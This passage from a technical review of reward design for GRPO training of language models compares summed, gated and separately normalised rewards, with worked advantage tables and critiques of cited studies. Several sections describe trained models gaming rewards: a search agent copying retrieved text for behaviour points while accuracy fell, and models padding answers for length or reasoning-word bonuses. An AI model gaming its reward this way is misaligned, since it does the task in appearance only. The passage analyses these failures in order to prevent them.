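Developers can also test the parser before training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites correct answers in equivalent forms and tests whether the scoring program still accepts them. It also tests whether the program rejects slightly wrong answers. The second test found a scoring program whose tolerance grew with the size of the number, so it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. For the calendar record, the equivalent forms could include reordered fields and extra spaces, and the wrong answers could include a meeting that lasts 31 minutes.

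## Adding, weighting and gating several rewards

Even with a reliable parser, the trainer has to turn several scores into one advantage per attempt. Each calendar record gets three scores: format, partial credit (the share of the five fields that match) and full correctness (1 if all five match). The table applies six rules to the four outputs from the first section, treated as one group. It assumes the parser can still read the record when the second pair of tags is missing. The column headings show the three scores in brackets, and each cell shows the reward followed by the GRPO advantage in brackets.

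| Rule | All right (1, 1, 1) | Wrong duration (1, 0.8, 0) | Tags missing (0, 1, 1) | Broken JSON (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 (+1.20) | 1.8 (+0.09) | 2 (+0.28) | 0 (−1.57) |
| Weighted sum (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 1 (+1.09) | 0.26 (−0.66) | 0.9 (+0.85) | 0 (−1.28) |
| Format × partial credit | 1 (+1.21) | 0.8 (+0.77) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.99) |
| Gate: all points need full correctness | 3 (+1.35) | 0 (−0.96) | 2 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.96) |
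| Gate: only format points need full correctness | 3 (+1.36) | 0.8 (−0.57) | 2 (+0.48) | 0 (−1.27) |
| Each score normalised separately, then added | (+1.17) | (+0.10) | (+0.31) | (−1.59) |

The plain sum slightly reinforces the record with the wrong duration, which earns 1.8 of 3 points. The weighted sum makes that record less likely. Multiplying format by partial credit does the most harm here, because it reinforces the wrong duration and discourages a fully correct record that lacks its tags. This product acts as a strict format check. Including full correctness in it would create an all-or-nothing reward.

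A gate can make either reward depend on the other. The product rewards correct fields only if the format is right, while both gates in the table reward format only if the record is right. If a gate that requires a correct record also covers partial credit, a record with four correct fields gets the same reward as broken JSON. Gating only the format points gives those two outputs different rewards.

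### Normalising each reward separately

The last rule in the table comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, January 2026), which argues that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. Its example compares two groups, each with two attempts and two rewards worth 0 or 1. In one group, the better attempt earns one reward and the other earns none, so the totals are 0 and 1. In the other group, the better attempt earns both rewards and the other earns none, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups (using the standard deviation that divides by $G-1$).

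GDPO normalises each reward $k$ within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the first group, one reward is the same for both attempts and contributes nothing, so the advantages are still ±0.71. In the second, both rewards contribute and the advantages are ±1.41. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't enlarge the updates. Without that step, some runs failed to converge.

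Liu and colleagues support GDPO by counting how many distinct advantage values it can produce, but more distinct values don't necessarily make a better update. They also give an incorrect example, in which three attempts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does the same, although they say its advantages would be nonzero. The first reward's advantages are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the second's are the opposite, so they cancel.

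GDPO is in effect a weighted sum with weights $w_k/\sigma_k$, which change from group to group. If four of eight attempts have the right format and one is correct, the standard deviations are 0.5 for format and 0.33 for correctness, so a point of correctness counts 1.5 times as much as a point of format. The three scores in the calendar group have similar spreads, so the last row of the table barely differs from the first.

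The division also removes the scale of each reward. A format bonus of 0.1 in the scoring program has the same effect as a bonus of 1, so the designer has to apply the weight $w_k$ after normalisation. A format weight of 0.1 then keeps the format advantages in an all-wrong group at a tenth of their usual size, which a small bonus under GRPO can't do, as the 0.1-bonus calculation showed. But if nearly every group in the batch is all wrong, rescaling across the batch makes these advantages large again.

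### Results on tool calls

In their main test on a small model, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 100 steps with ToolRL's correctness and format rewards, using groups of four. They averaged its scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
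| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller on the 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. Some of the gain may come from rebalancing the two rewards, since ToolRL's correctness reward spans six points and its format reward only one, while GDPO puts them on the same scale. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would have tested this. The GRPO baseline also looks low, since *ToolRL* reported 46.2% for the same model and rewards, though the two teams may have scored the benchmark differently.

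Without division by the standard deviation, the model learned to make calls about as well as under GRPO but never produced the required format in testing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Judging by the rewards, a more specific cause may be that the format reward had too little influence on the updates. If about 5% of attempts start out well formatted, only about 18% of groups of four contain one, and even in those groups the correctness reward varies much more and can outweigh the format point. Dividing by the standard deviation gives full-sized updates to groups whose attempts differ only in format, which helped here because the model needed to learn the format.

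Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write code with rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. Adding the third reward lowered the share of tests passed on all four benchmarks under GDPO, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, but raised it on three of the four under GRPO. Errors became rarer under both methods. The difference may arise because GDPO normalises each reward separately, which gives an easy extra reward as much weight as the main one unless the designer lowers its weight.

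*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that predicts several attributes from an image. On a product dataset, GDPO had smaller errors for weight (26.2% against 30.9%) and dimensions, but was slightly worse at predicting whether a product can be folded. On a nutrition dataset, GDPO's average error was larger (38.7% against 35.0%). Each figure comes from a single trained model.

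Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) arrived at the same per-reward normalisation, without the rescaling across the batch, in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* Their method raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points over GRPO on a 2-billion-parameter vision model rewarded for format and for naming the right category. A reward that every attempt earns cancels out, so the format reward can dominate the total only before it saturates, whereas they argue that it saturates early and then dominates. Separate normalisation could even make the problem worse just before saturation. If seven of eight attempts have the right format, the eighth gets −2.65 for format, enough to cancel the +2.65 it would get for being the only correct one.

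### When a smaller weight doesn't help

The most useful finding in *GDPO* is that an easy reward can dominate training under both methods, whatever weight the designer gives it. Liu and colleagues found this when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one point for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a similar run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

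They then reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.25, and separately tried gating it so that only correct answers could receive it. The table shows accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, with the share of answers over the length limit in brackets. The untrained model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO | GDPO with gate |
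|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Halving the weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, at least 95% of answers stayed within the limit, and accuracy was below the untrained model's. With the gate, the model gave long answers much more often, and accuracy was higher at every weight under both methods.

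Suppose short answers to a problem are right with probability $p_s$ and long ones with probability $p_l$, and the length reward has weight $w$. Without a gate, a short answer earns $p_s + w$ on average and a long one earns $p_l$, so long reasoning earns more only if it raises the success rate by more than $w$. At a weight of 0.5, that means 50 percentage points, and few problems have a gap that large. If the length reward is gated on correctness, a short answer earns $p_s(1+w)$ on average, so long reasoning earns more whenever $p_l > p_s(1+w)$.

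If short answers to a hard problem succeed 20% of the time and long ones 30%, the ungated rule with a weight of 0.25 gives short answers an average reward of 0.45 and long ones 0.30. The gated rule gives 0.25 and 0.30, so it favours longer reasoning. At a weight of 1, the gated rule also favours short answers, by 0.40 to 0.30. The weight therefore matters again once the gate is in place, and in the experiment the share of long answers rose steadily as the gated weight fell.

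"Whatever its weight" covers only the four weights tested, and a much smaller one would presumably have had more effect. AIME also has only 30 problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 67.8% to 69.3% without the gate and 68.3% to 71.2% with it. The length limit conflicts with accuracy throughout training, whereas a format rule may not reduce accuracy once the model has learned the format, so the length limit is most like a format reward early in training.

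### A search agent that gained reward and lost accuracy

Verma met the same problem with more rewards. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. With a correctness reward alone, the agent often answered from memory, so Verma added rewards for the behaviour it lacked:

$$r = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid calls}$$

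$F_1$ measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer's wording comes from the retrieved passages. The three penalties apply to the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed calls.

At step 500, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. The grounding score was about 88%, and the agent made roughly one search per question. These figures are consistent with an agent that searches once and copies something from the result, which earns most of the behaviour points whether or not the answer is right. Around step 1,302, the outputs grew until they hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again around step 1,416.

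Verma concluded that no choice of weights would fix a sum in which every part pays independently, and replaced it with a gate:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,s(F_1)\,\bigl(\text{the other four terms}\bigr), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor in front of the behaviour terms is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this to a hard switch because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't need that because it never differentiates the reward. The real benefit is that a half-right answer gives the behaviour terms partial weight. Multiplying them by $F_1$ alone would do nearly the same.

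The gate also switches off the penalties. A wrong answer after twenty searches is penalized no more than a wrong answer after two, so nothing discourages pointless searching on questions the agent gets wrong. Applying the gate to the grounding bonus and leaving a small search penalty outside it would avoid this, though Verma doesn't report trying it.

Later runs showed that the linear sum was not enough on its own to cause a collapse. When Verma removed the gate from the final system, training with the linear sum did not collapse, though the system performed worse. That system apparently also used Clip-Cov, a method that holds back updates to the tokens that most reduce the variety of the outputs. Removing the extra rewards did not prevent a collapse either. A run with only the F1 reward collapsed at around step 600, after the agent began making excessive searches.

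How much accuracy the gate added is unclear. Verma evaluated the best gated model twice, each time with 500 questions per dataset, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a discrepancy Verma doesn't resolve. The lower average is below the 26.8% that the model trained with the linear sum reached before its accuracy declined, although the evaluations may not be comparable. The results are a plausible example of how a sum can fail, but they come from one practitioner, mostly with one run per setting, which is too little data to estimate how often this happens.

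### Why separate normalisation failed there

Verma also tried normalising the five rewards separately and called this GDPO. It is Verma's own variant, though it shares its central step with NVIDIA's method of the same name. None of the four versions beat the gated reward. The first failed, the second became unstable and crashed, the third ran out of memory at around step 213 without learning anything, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma gives no accuracy for the first two.

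Verma attributes this to correlations among the five rewards. A trajectory that searches well tends to be better grounded but scores worse on cost, so the separate advantages partly cancel. Suppose only one of eight attempts is correct, and only that attempt made an extra search. Its advantage is +2.65 for correctness and −2.65 for cost, while the other seven get −0.38 and +0.38. With equal weights, every attempt's total advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the trainer had instead subtracted a 0.05 penalty for the extra search from the correctness reward before computing advantages, the correct attempt would have kept its +2.65.

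NVIDIA's tool-calling task was much less exposed to this. It had only two rewards, so correctness made up half of the total, compared with a fifth in an equally weighted version of Verma's. Format and correctness also rarely conflict in a tool call, whereas a multi-step question may need the extra search that the cost term penalises. Verma's gate had already dealt with the behaviour points, so normalising each reward separately had less to fix.

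Implementation could also explain the difference. NVIDIA found that removing the rescaling across the batch sometimes prevented convergence, and Verma doesn't say whether the variant included it. Running out of memory is not evidence for or against a method. NVIDIA's five-run averages are the stronger evidence where there are two compatible rewards. Verma's failures are mainly a warning against treating several minor rewards as equal in importance to correctness.

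### More rewards, lower accuracy

The number of rewards may matter less than what each one is given for. In *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions, with five runs for each of three rewards. All three rewards were zero for any output without the required tags.

| Reward | Parts and weights | Accuracy | Average length |
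|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% | 287 tokens |
| With length and repetition | Accuracy 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05 | 22.8% | 412 tokens |
| With reasoning words as well | Accuracy 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05, reasoning words 0.1 | 29.9% | 385 tokens |

Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better because extra parts create conflicting updates. But the reward with five parts scored higher than the one with four, so the number of parts alone can't explain the results. The two weaker rewards share a length term that rises with answer length up to 500 tokens, whether the answer is right or wrong. After weighting, lengthening a very short answer to 500 tokens adds 0.1 to the reward if the answer is correct and 0.08 if it is wrong.

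When every answer in a group is wrong but well formatted, a difference of 0.08 is most of what varies, even though accuracy is worth 0.8, and GRPO scales it up to the size a difference in accuracy would have. The repetition term was meant to stop padding, but it can subtract at most 0.05. Three of the five runs with the four-part reward collapsed, and Pradipta found that the model had learned to write long responses with no content. The 22.8% therefore averages failed runs with working ones and doesn't describe a typical model.

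The reasoning-word reward had a milder version of the same problem. It gave credit for phrases such as "Step 1" and "First", and nearly every output came to include them, compared with 64.9% under the simple reward. Answers that contained these phrases were right about half the time under all three rewards, so rewarding the phrases didn't improve the reasoning.

The thesis changed the format weight and the number of reward parts at the same time, and groups of six leave many prompts without a correct attempt. A run that removed only the length term would have shown whether that term caused the damage. It would also have been useful to test gating the length term on a correct answer, so that wrong answers could not earn the bonus.

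### What a gate costs

With a gate on correctness, when every attempt in a group is wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, just as under an all-or-nothing reward. Verma warns that a gate can recreate the all-zero start that partial credit was supposed to fix, and treats gating only as a remedy for reward hacking.

A gated format bonus also teaches format slowly. If only one attempt in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 whether or not it earned the bonus, because normalisation removes the difference. The bonus matters only when the group contains at least one correct attempt with the right format and at least one correct attempt without it. If 40% of attempts have the right format, independently of correctness, this happens in about 10% of groups at a success rate of 10%, and in about 78% at a success rate of 50%. A gated bonus is therefore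 reasonable for tidying up the format of a model that already solves the task, but poor for teaching a format from scratch.

An easier gate condition loses less signal because more attempts meet it. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of gates for tool calls. The right tool name earns 0.4. If the name is right, exactly the right set of parameter names earns another 0.3, and if those are right too, a fully correct set of values earns the last 0.3. The reward also includes a small format term.

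For the `create_event` call, the chain gives 0.7 for a wrong duration, 0.4 for a missing topic, and 0 for the wrong tool, whatever its arguments. *ToolRL*'s sum gave a call to the wrong tool most of the credit. ToolRLA's product also avoids this, but the chain is stricter about values. A call with one wrong value earns the same 0.7 as a call with five, so the policy gets no credit for fixing one of several errors.

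In the cleanest comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on all the data with each of three rewards. On API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, the chain of gates scored 66.7%, *ToolRL*'s sum 64.3% and an all-or-nothing reward 60.5%. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the scores were 59.6%, 57.7% and 53.9%. The chain of gates led the sum by about two points on each benchmark, or 14 questions on API-Bank. Its lead on API-Bank grew to 6.9 points when all the runs used a scheduler that selects prompts near the model's current ability.

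The weights within the chain mattered less than the gates. Across seven settings of the weights, all with the scheduler, API-Bank accuracy ranged from 69.3% to 72.5%, compared with 65.3% for *ToolRL*'s sum. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gained little. It reached 63.8% with both the gates and the scheduler, about four questions better than the 63.2% *ToolRL* had reported. A weak model may fail the name check too often for the later gates to matter, though the paper doesn't test this.

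### Giving each field its own credit

All of these rules produce one advantage for the whole output, so correct and wrong fields get the same training signal. In AnchorCredit, Li and colleagues instead give each part of the output its own advantage, which also requires working out which parts of the reasoning led to which field. Jian and colleagues similarly applied the schema reward for SQL only to the text up to the point where the model named its tables.

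It starts like GDPO, by normalising each field's reward within the group, but keeps the results separate. The tokens of a field's value get that field's advantage. To divide the reasoning among the fields, the trainer uses the model's attention, the internal weights for how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. For each sentence of the reasoning, it averages the attention from each field's value to that sentence and converts the averages into shares that add up to 1.

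With three fields, a sentence might have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The largest gap between neighbouring shares is 0.5, and multiplying it by the number of fields gives 1.5, which is above the method's threshold of 0.5. The sentence therefore gets the first field's advantage. Shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 give only 0.12, so the sentence gets the advantage of the whole output instead. If a sentence clearly belongs to several fields, the method averages their advantages. If those advantages have opposite signs, it uses the advantage of the field with the largest share.

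For the calendar record, this would stop partial credit from reinforcing a wrong duration along with four correct fields. When all eight attempts get the duration wrong, the durations all get the same score, so their tokens have an advantage of about zero, while the correct fields are still reinforced.

On the product dataset, with one trained model per method, adding AnchorCredit to GRPO reduced the weight error of Qwen3.5-4B from 30.9% to 25.1% and the dimension error from 22.5% to 19.7%. Across three training runs per method, the average weight error fell from 28.4% to 26.1% and the average dimension error from 21.2% to 20.2%, so the gain remained but was less than half as large. Adding AnchorCredit to GDPO also improved all three product measures.

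Complete records also improved. In a dialogue task where the model tracks a user's requests, the share of turns with every required value correct rose from 75.3% to 81.3%. This matters for structured outputs because better accuracy on individual fields doesn't guarantee more usable records.

Most of the benefit came from giving credit to the reasoning. When Li and colleagues gave separate credit only to the value tokens, the weight error hardly changed, at 30.8%. Giving it only to the reasoning sentences reduced the error to 25.3%. The reasoning has probably largely determined the value by the time the model writes it, so crediting the value tokens alone has little effect. A model that outputs JSON without any reasoning may therefore gain much less.

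The method needs fields that a program can score separately and locate in the text. It also needs an extra pass through the model to read the attention weights, which took about 13% of each training step. Attention is only an indirect sign of which sentence influenced which field, but it matched sentences to fields better than keyword search did. Measured against a larger model's labels on the base model's own outputs, its F1 was 76.5%, compared with 61.1% for keywords.

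## Getting the first correct outputs

Crediting each field separately helps when the model gets some fields right. When the model almost never produces a correct output, a designer can score different failures differently, make sure the training data includes prompts the model can sometimes solve, or fine-tune the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) compared changes to the reward with changes to the data. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in star-shaped networks, where several branches run from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes in no particular order, and the model must write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. In one small example, the connections are 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199, and the path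 from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. The reward is 1 if the model writes the right path in a box and 0 otherwise.

The hard version has ten branches, each with ten nodes including the centre, so the prompt lists 90 connections. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without mistakes would succeed 10% of the time. The untrained model never succeeded, which suggests that it usually made mistakes while following the branch.

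### Four methods that never earned a reward

Dr. GRPO failed, as expected, because every attempt earned 0. The other three methods were meant to cope better with rare rewards.

VinePPO scores each step of the reasoning. It estimates the value $V$ of an unfinished solution by letting the policy complete it several times, here three, and averaging the rewards. The advantage of a step is the change in value:

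$$A_{\text{step}} = V(\text{after the step}) - V(\text{before the step})$$

If one of three completions succeeds before a step and two of three succeed after it, the step gets an advantage of +1/3. On the hard graphs no completion succeeded, so every value and every advantage was 0.

Progress rewards use the same difference in value, but a separate model, called the prover, completes the solutions. The standard prover, the best of four attempts by the starting model, also never succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these provers, 50% to 60% of the steps had nonzero advantages, but the policy still failed, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. A strong prover can recover from a poor step, so its success doesn't show that the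 policy could have succeeded from there. Both provers had also learned from easier graphs, so the experiment needed a model that could already do the task.

The fourth method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the policy for getting at least one of $N$ attempts right. Prakash and Buvanesh blame its failure on weights that become very large when the failure rate $p$ is close to 1. By the published formula, though, the weight on a wrong attempt is

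$$\frac{N(1-p^{N-1})}{1-p^N}$$

which stays between 7 and 8 for $N = 8$, whatever the failure rate. A more likely cause is that nearly every attempt got this negative weight, with no correct attempt to balance it. Clipping the weights to 3 didn't help.

All four methods solved graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the untrained model got right about 20% of the time. That makes a basic coding error unlikely. However, the sampling was fairly narrow, with five attempts per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. In tests on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Zeng and colleagues found that training at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 worked better than training at 0.6 and 0.8. More varied sampling might have produced an occasional correct path.

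### Adding easier prompts

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the problem by changing the training data while keeping the algorithm and reward the same. They trained with Dr. GRPO on an equal mix of the hard graphs and easier ones.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|
| None | Never solved |
| Five branches of five nodes | About 85% solved |
| Two branches of five nodes | Not solved |
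| Five branches of two nodes | Not solved |
| All three kinds | Solved, with training reward reaching 1.0 |

A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard ones, so most of the skill carried over from the easier task.

The model learned habits from the easiest graphs that don't work on the hard ones. On graphs with two branches, it learned to check two branches and then answer. On graphs with two nodes per branch, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. It is hard to predict which easy prompts will transfer, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty. They tested this on one model and one artificial task.

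For structured outputs, a designer can shorten the record. At 50% accuracy per field, cutting the record from ten fields to three raises the share of groups of eight with both correct and incorrect outputs from 0.8% to 66%. But three-field records won't help if the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in requests where one date determines several fields.

### Matching the prompts to the model

Easier data can also hurt a stronger model. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of about 8,000 math problems. The easy set combined GSM8K with level 1 of the MATH dataset, the medium set covered MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered levels 3 to 5.

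Mistral did worse as the training problems became harder. On the hard set, its responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, with its lowest accuracy and shortest responses after training on the easy set.

The models' scores before training help explain this. Mistral solved 21.2% of GSM8K and 4.2% of the MATH-500 test. If all problems in each test were equally hard, about 85% of groups of eight would have mixed results on GSM8K, but only 29% on MATH-500. Qwen started at 88.2% and 64.6%, which gives 63% and 97% by the same calculation. Mistral therefore had more to learn from the easy set, and Qwen from the harder one. Training on the easy set raised Mistral's GSM8K score to 75.0%.

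### Graded rewards when success is rare

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. They tested this on a single problem from the AIME 2025 competition and on a film quotation that the model had to reproduce exactly. For the quotation, the graded reward was higher when fewer character edits were needed to turn the output into the target.

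The AIME problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The solutions lie on two lines, which contain 67 and 51 of the pairs. Both lines pass through the origin, so the answer is 117, and counting the origin twice gives 118. A 32-billion-parameter judge checked each attempt for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The right answer earned 1 regardless of milestones, and an answer of 118 earned 0.6. An attempt lost 0.3 for repeating itself without reaching the answer and 0.5 for not ending with a boxed answer, but the total could not fall below 0.

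Later milestones are worth more, which discourages the policy from stopping early. An attempt that reaches three milestones scores only 0.20, compared with 0.45 if each were worth 0.15. The repetition penalty stops the policy from collecting the early points by repeating the first steps.

| Task and model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
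| Quotation, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The graded reward made a large difference for two models, both of which already succeeded occasionally. Qwen3-8B, which had produced the exact quotation in none of 10,000 samples, didn't learn it under either reward. These results therefore don't contradict the path-finding study, where the starting success rate was also zero. They are stronger evidence for using graded rewards when a model rarely succeeds than when it never does.

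The jump to 92.2% was also measured on the training problem itself, and the reward used milestones written for that problem. It shows that the reward could guide the policy to one answer, but not that the model became better at mathematics. Scoring a record field by field is much easier to extend to new prompts, because a program can apply the same rule to each one.

A graded reward can also rank failures without giving points for partly correct answers. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes training DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model far larger than a small language model, to write optimisation code. A correct result earned 1, a wrong numerical result 0, an infeasible model or missing code −0.1, and a syntax error −0.15. On 93 hard tasks, average accuracy was 26.9% before training, 34.4% after training with these rewards, and 25.5% after training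 with rewards of only 0 and 1.

The trainer subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so small differences between failure rewards produced only small advantages. If half of an all-wrong group earns 0 and half earns −0.15, the advantages are ±0.075. One correct attempt among seven wrong results gets +0.875. Excluding timeouts and other attempts that the solver couldn't judge raised accuracy further, to 35.9%.

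### Switching to full correctness

Clay and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model to make the right answer to the AIME problem extremely unlikely. Under the graded reward, this model's average reward rose to about 0.6 and levelled off, and the model never gave the right answer. They present the rise as evidence that the model relearned the intermediate steps. But an attempt can earn 0.6, the highest reward available without the right answer, either by reaching all five milestones or by answering 118.

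Close approximations cause a similar problem in the quotation task. The target has 68 characters, so an output with one wrong character earns about 0.985. A model that had first been fine-tuned on the quotation produced exact copies less often with this partial-credit reward than with an all-or-nothing one.

The 2025 DELTA study by Sun and colleagues, known as the *RL Grokking Recipe*, changes the reward during training to avoid this. On programming problems that the model could not solve at first, the trainer initially rewards each passed test, then rewards only passing all of them. The first reward improves the policy until it occasionally passes every test, and the second stops reinforcing programs that pass only most of them. Prakash and Buvanesh cite the study as concurrent work that escaped the zero-reward barrier with a strategy similar to theirs, so easier data may also have contributed.

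Switching too early brings back the all-zero groups, while switching too late gives half-right outputs more time to crowd out correct ones, which is the stall that Shang and colleagues analysed. An untested but reasonable rule of thumb is to switch when about one attempt in ten is fully correct, since more than half of groups of eight will then contain both correct and incorrect attempts. The trainer should measure full correctness directly instead of inferring it from the graded reward.

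The designer can also reduce partial credit gradually. Suppose a group has one correct attempt, four half-right ones and three wrong ones. Under GRPO, the advantages change as follows.

| Attempts | Half-right earns 0.5 | Half-right earns 0.1 | Half-right earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | +1.89 | +2.62 | +2.65 |
| 4 half-right | +0.38 | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| 3 wrong | −1.13 | −0.56 | −0.38 |

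Half-right attempts stop getting a positive advantage once they earn less than 0.25. But in groups without a correct attempt, even a small partial reward keeps the signal at full size, as with the 0.1 reward for SQL queries that run. That signal therefore disappears all at once when the partial reward is finally reduced to zero.

### Fixed, gradual and abrupt schedules

*ToolRL* compared fixed rewards for tool calls with schedules that shifted the emphasis from format to correctness, so that the model would learn the format first. The schedules did not remove partial credit. The table gives the range of the correctness reward divided by the range of the format reward, then accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard.

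| Schedule | Correctness ÷ format | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Fixed, with less weight on correctness | 2 | 39.5% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Abrupt change after 30 steps | 2, then 12 | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.3% |
| Gradual change | 1, rising to 3 | 45.7% | 53.8% | 46.9% |

*ToolRL* concludes that gradual changes help and abrupt ones hurt. The gradual schedule beat the fixed one by 0.8 and 2.8 points on the two 3-billion-parameter models, but was slightly worse on the smallest model. The abrupt schedule scored lowest on all three models, but only 0.6 to 1.1 points below the fixed reward with a ratio of 2, so the sudden change itself seems to have done little damage.

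According to the published formulas, the two schedules also end at different ratios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the speed of the change. For the smallest model, nearly all the difference came from recognising when no tool was relevant, where it scored 57% with the gradual schedule and 11% with the abrupt one. Its score for the structure of simple calls was about 78% with both. These results are weak evidence against an abrupt switch to full correctness, which *ToolRL* didn't test.

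Adjusting a reward on a schedule during training can't fix it if it rewards the wrong behaviour. When *ToolRL* added a bonus for reasoning length, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 33.2%. Gradually raising the target length lowered it further, to 28.5%.

### Replaying a success or shifting the baseline

When the model solves a prompt, the trainer can save the solution. If every attempt in a later group for that prompt fails, the trainer replaces one failure with the saved solution, so the group contains both correct and incorrect outputs. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* tested this in 200-step runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without prior supervised training.

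With replay, the model's own success rate on the hard training prompts it targeted rose from 4.4% to 37.8% in the last quarter of training. But accuracy on separate validation problems peaked at 49.7% and ended at 42.7%, compared with 50.0% and 48.0% for ordinary GRPO. The model may have learned particular saved solutions more than a general method. The trainer also treated each saved solution as if the current policy had just written it, without correcting for how unlikely the policy now was to produce it.

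In another run, when no attempt in a group earned more than 0, the trainer subtracted a baseline of 0.1 from each reward instead of the group average, so every failure got a negative advantage. This sped up early learning but later made the outputs more random and 2.3 times as long. Validation accuracy peaked at 47.2% and ended at 44.4%.

The differences between the peaks are small compared with the noise. The runs started from identical weights, but their first validation scores ranged from 33.9% to 40.1% because of small numerical differences in the computation. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either method, though it doesn't rule out a small benefit.

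The fixed comparison point that Nie and colleagues tested helped much more, but ordinary GRPO had barely improved the model in their setting, whereas it already worked well here. Neither replay nor a shifted baseline creates a first success, because replay needs a saved solution and a shifted baseline only discourages the failures that the policy sampled.

### Supervised warm-up

Fine-tuning on examples in the required format can teach the model both the format and skills it lacks, so reinforcement learning may not need a format reward. But the model may also learn to imitate a narrow set of answers and then explore less.

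*ToolRL* compared GRPO from the original instruction-tuned models (a cold start) with GRPO after fine-tuning on 400 examples.

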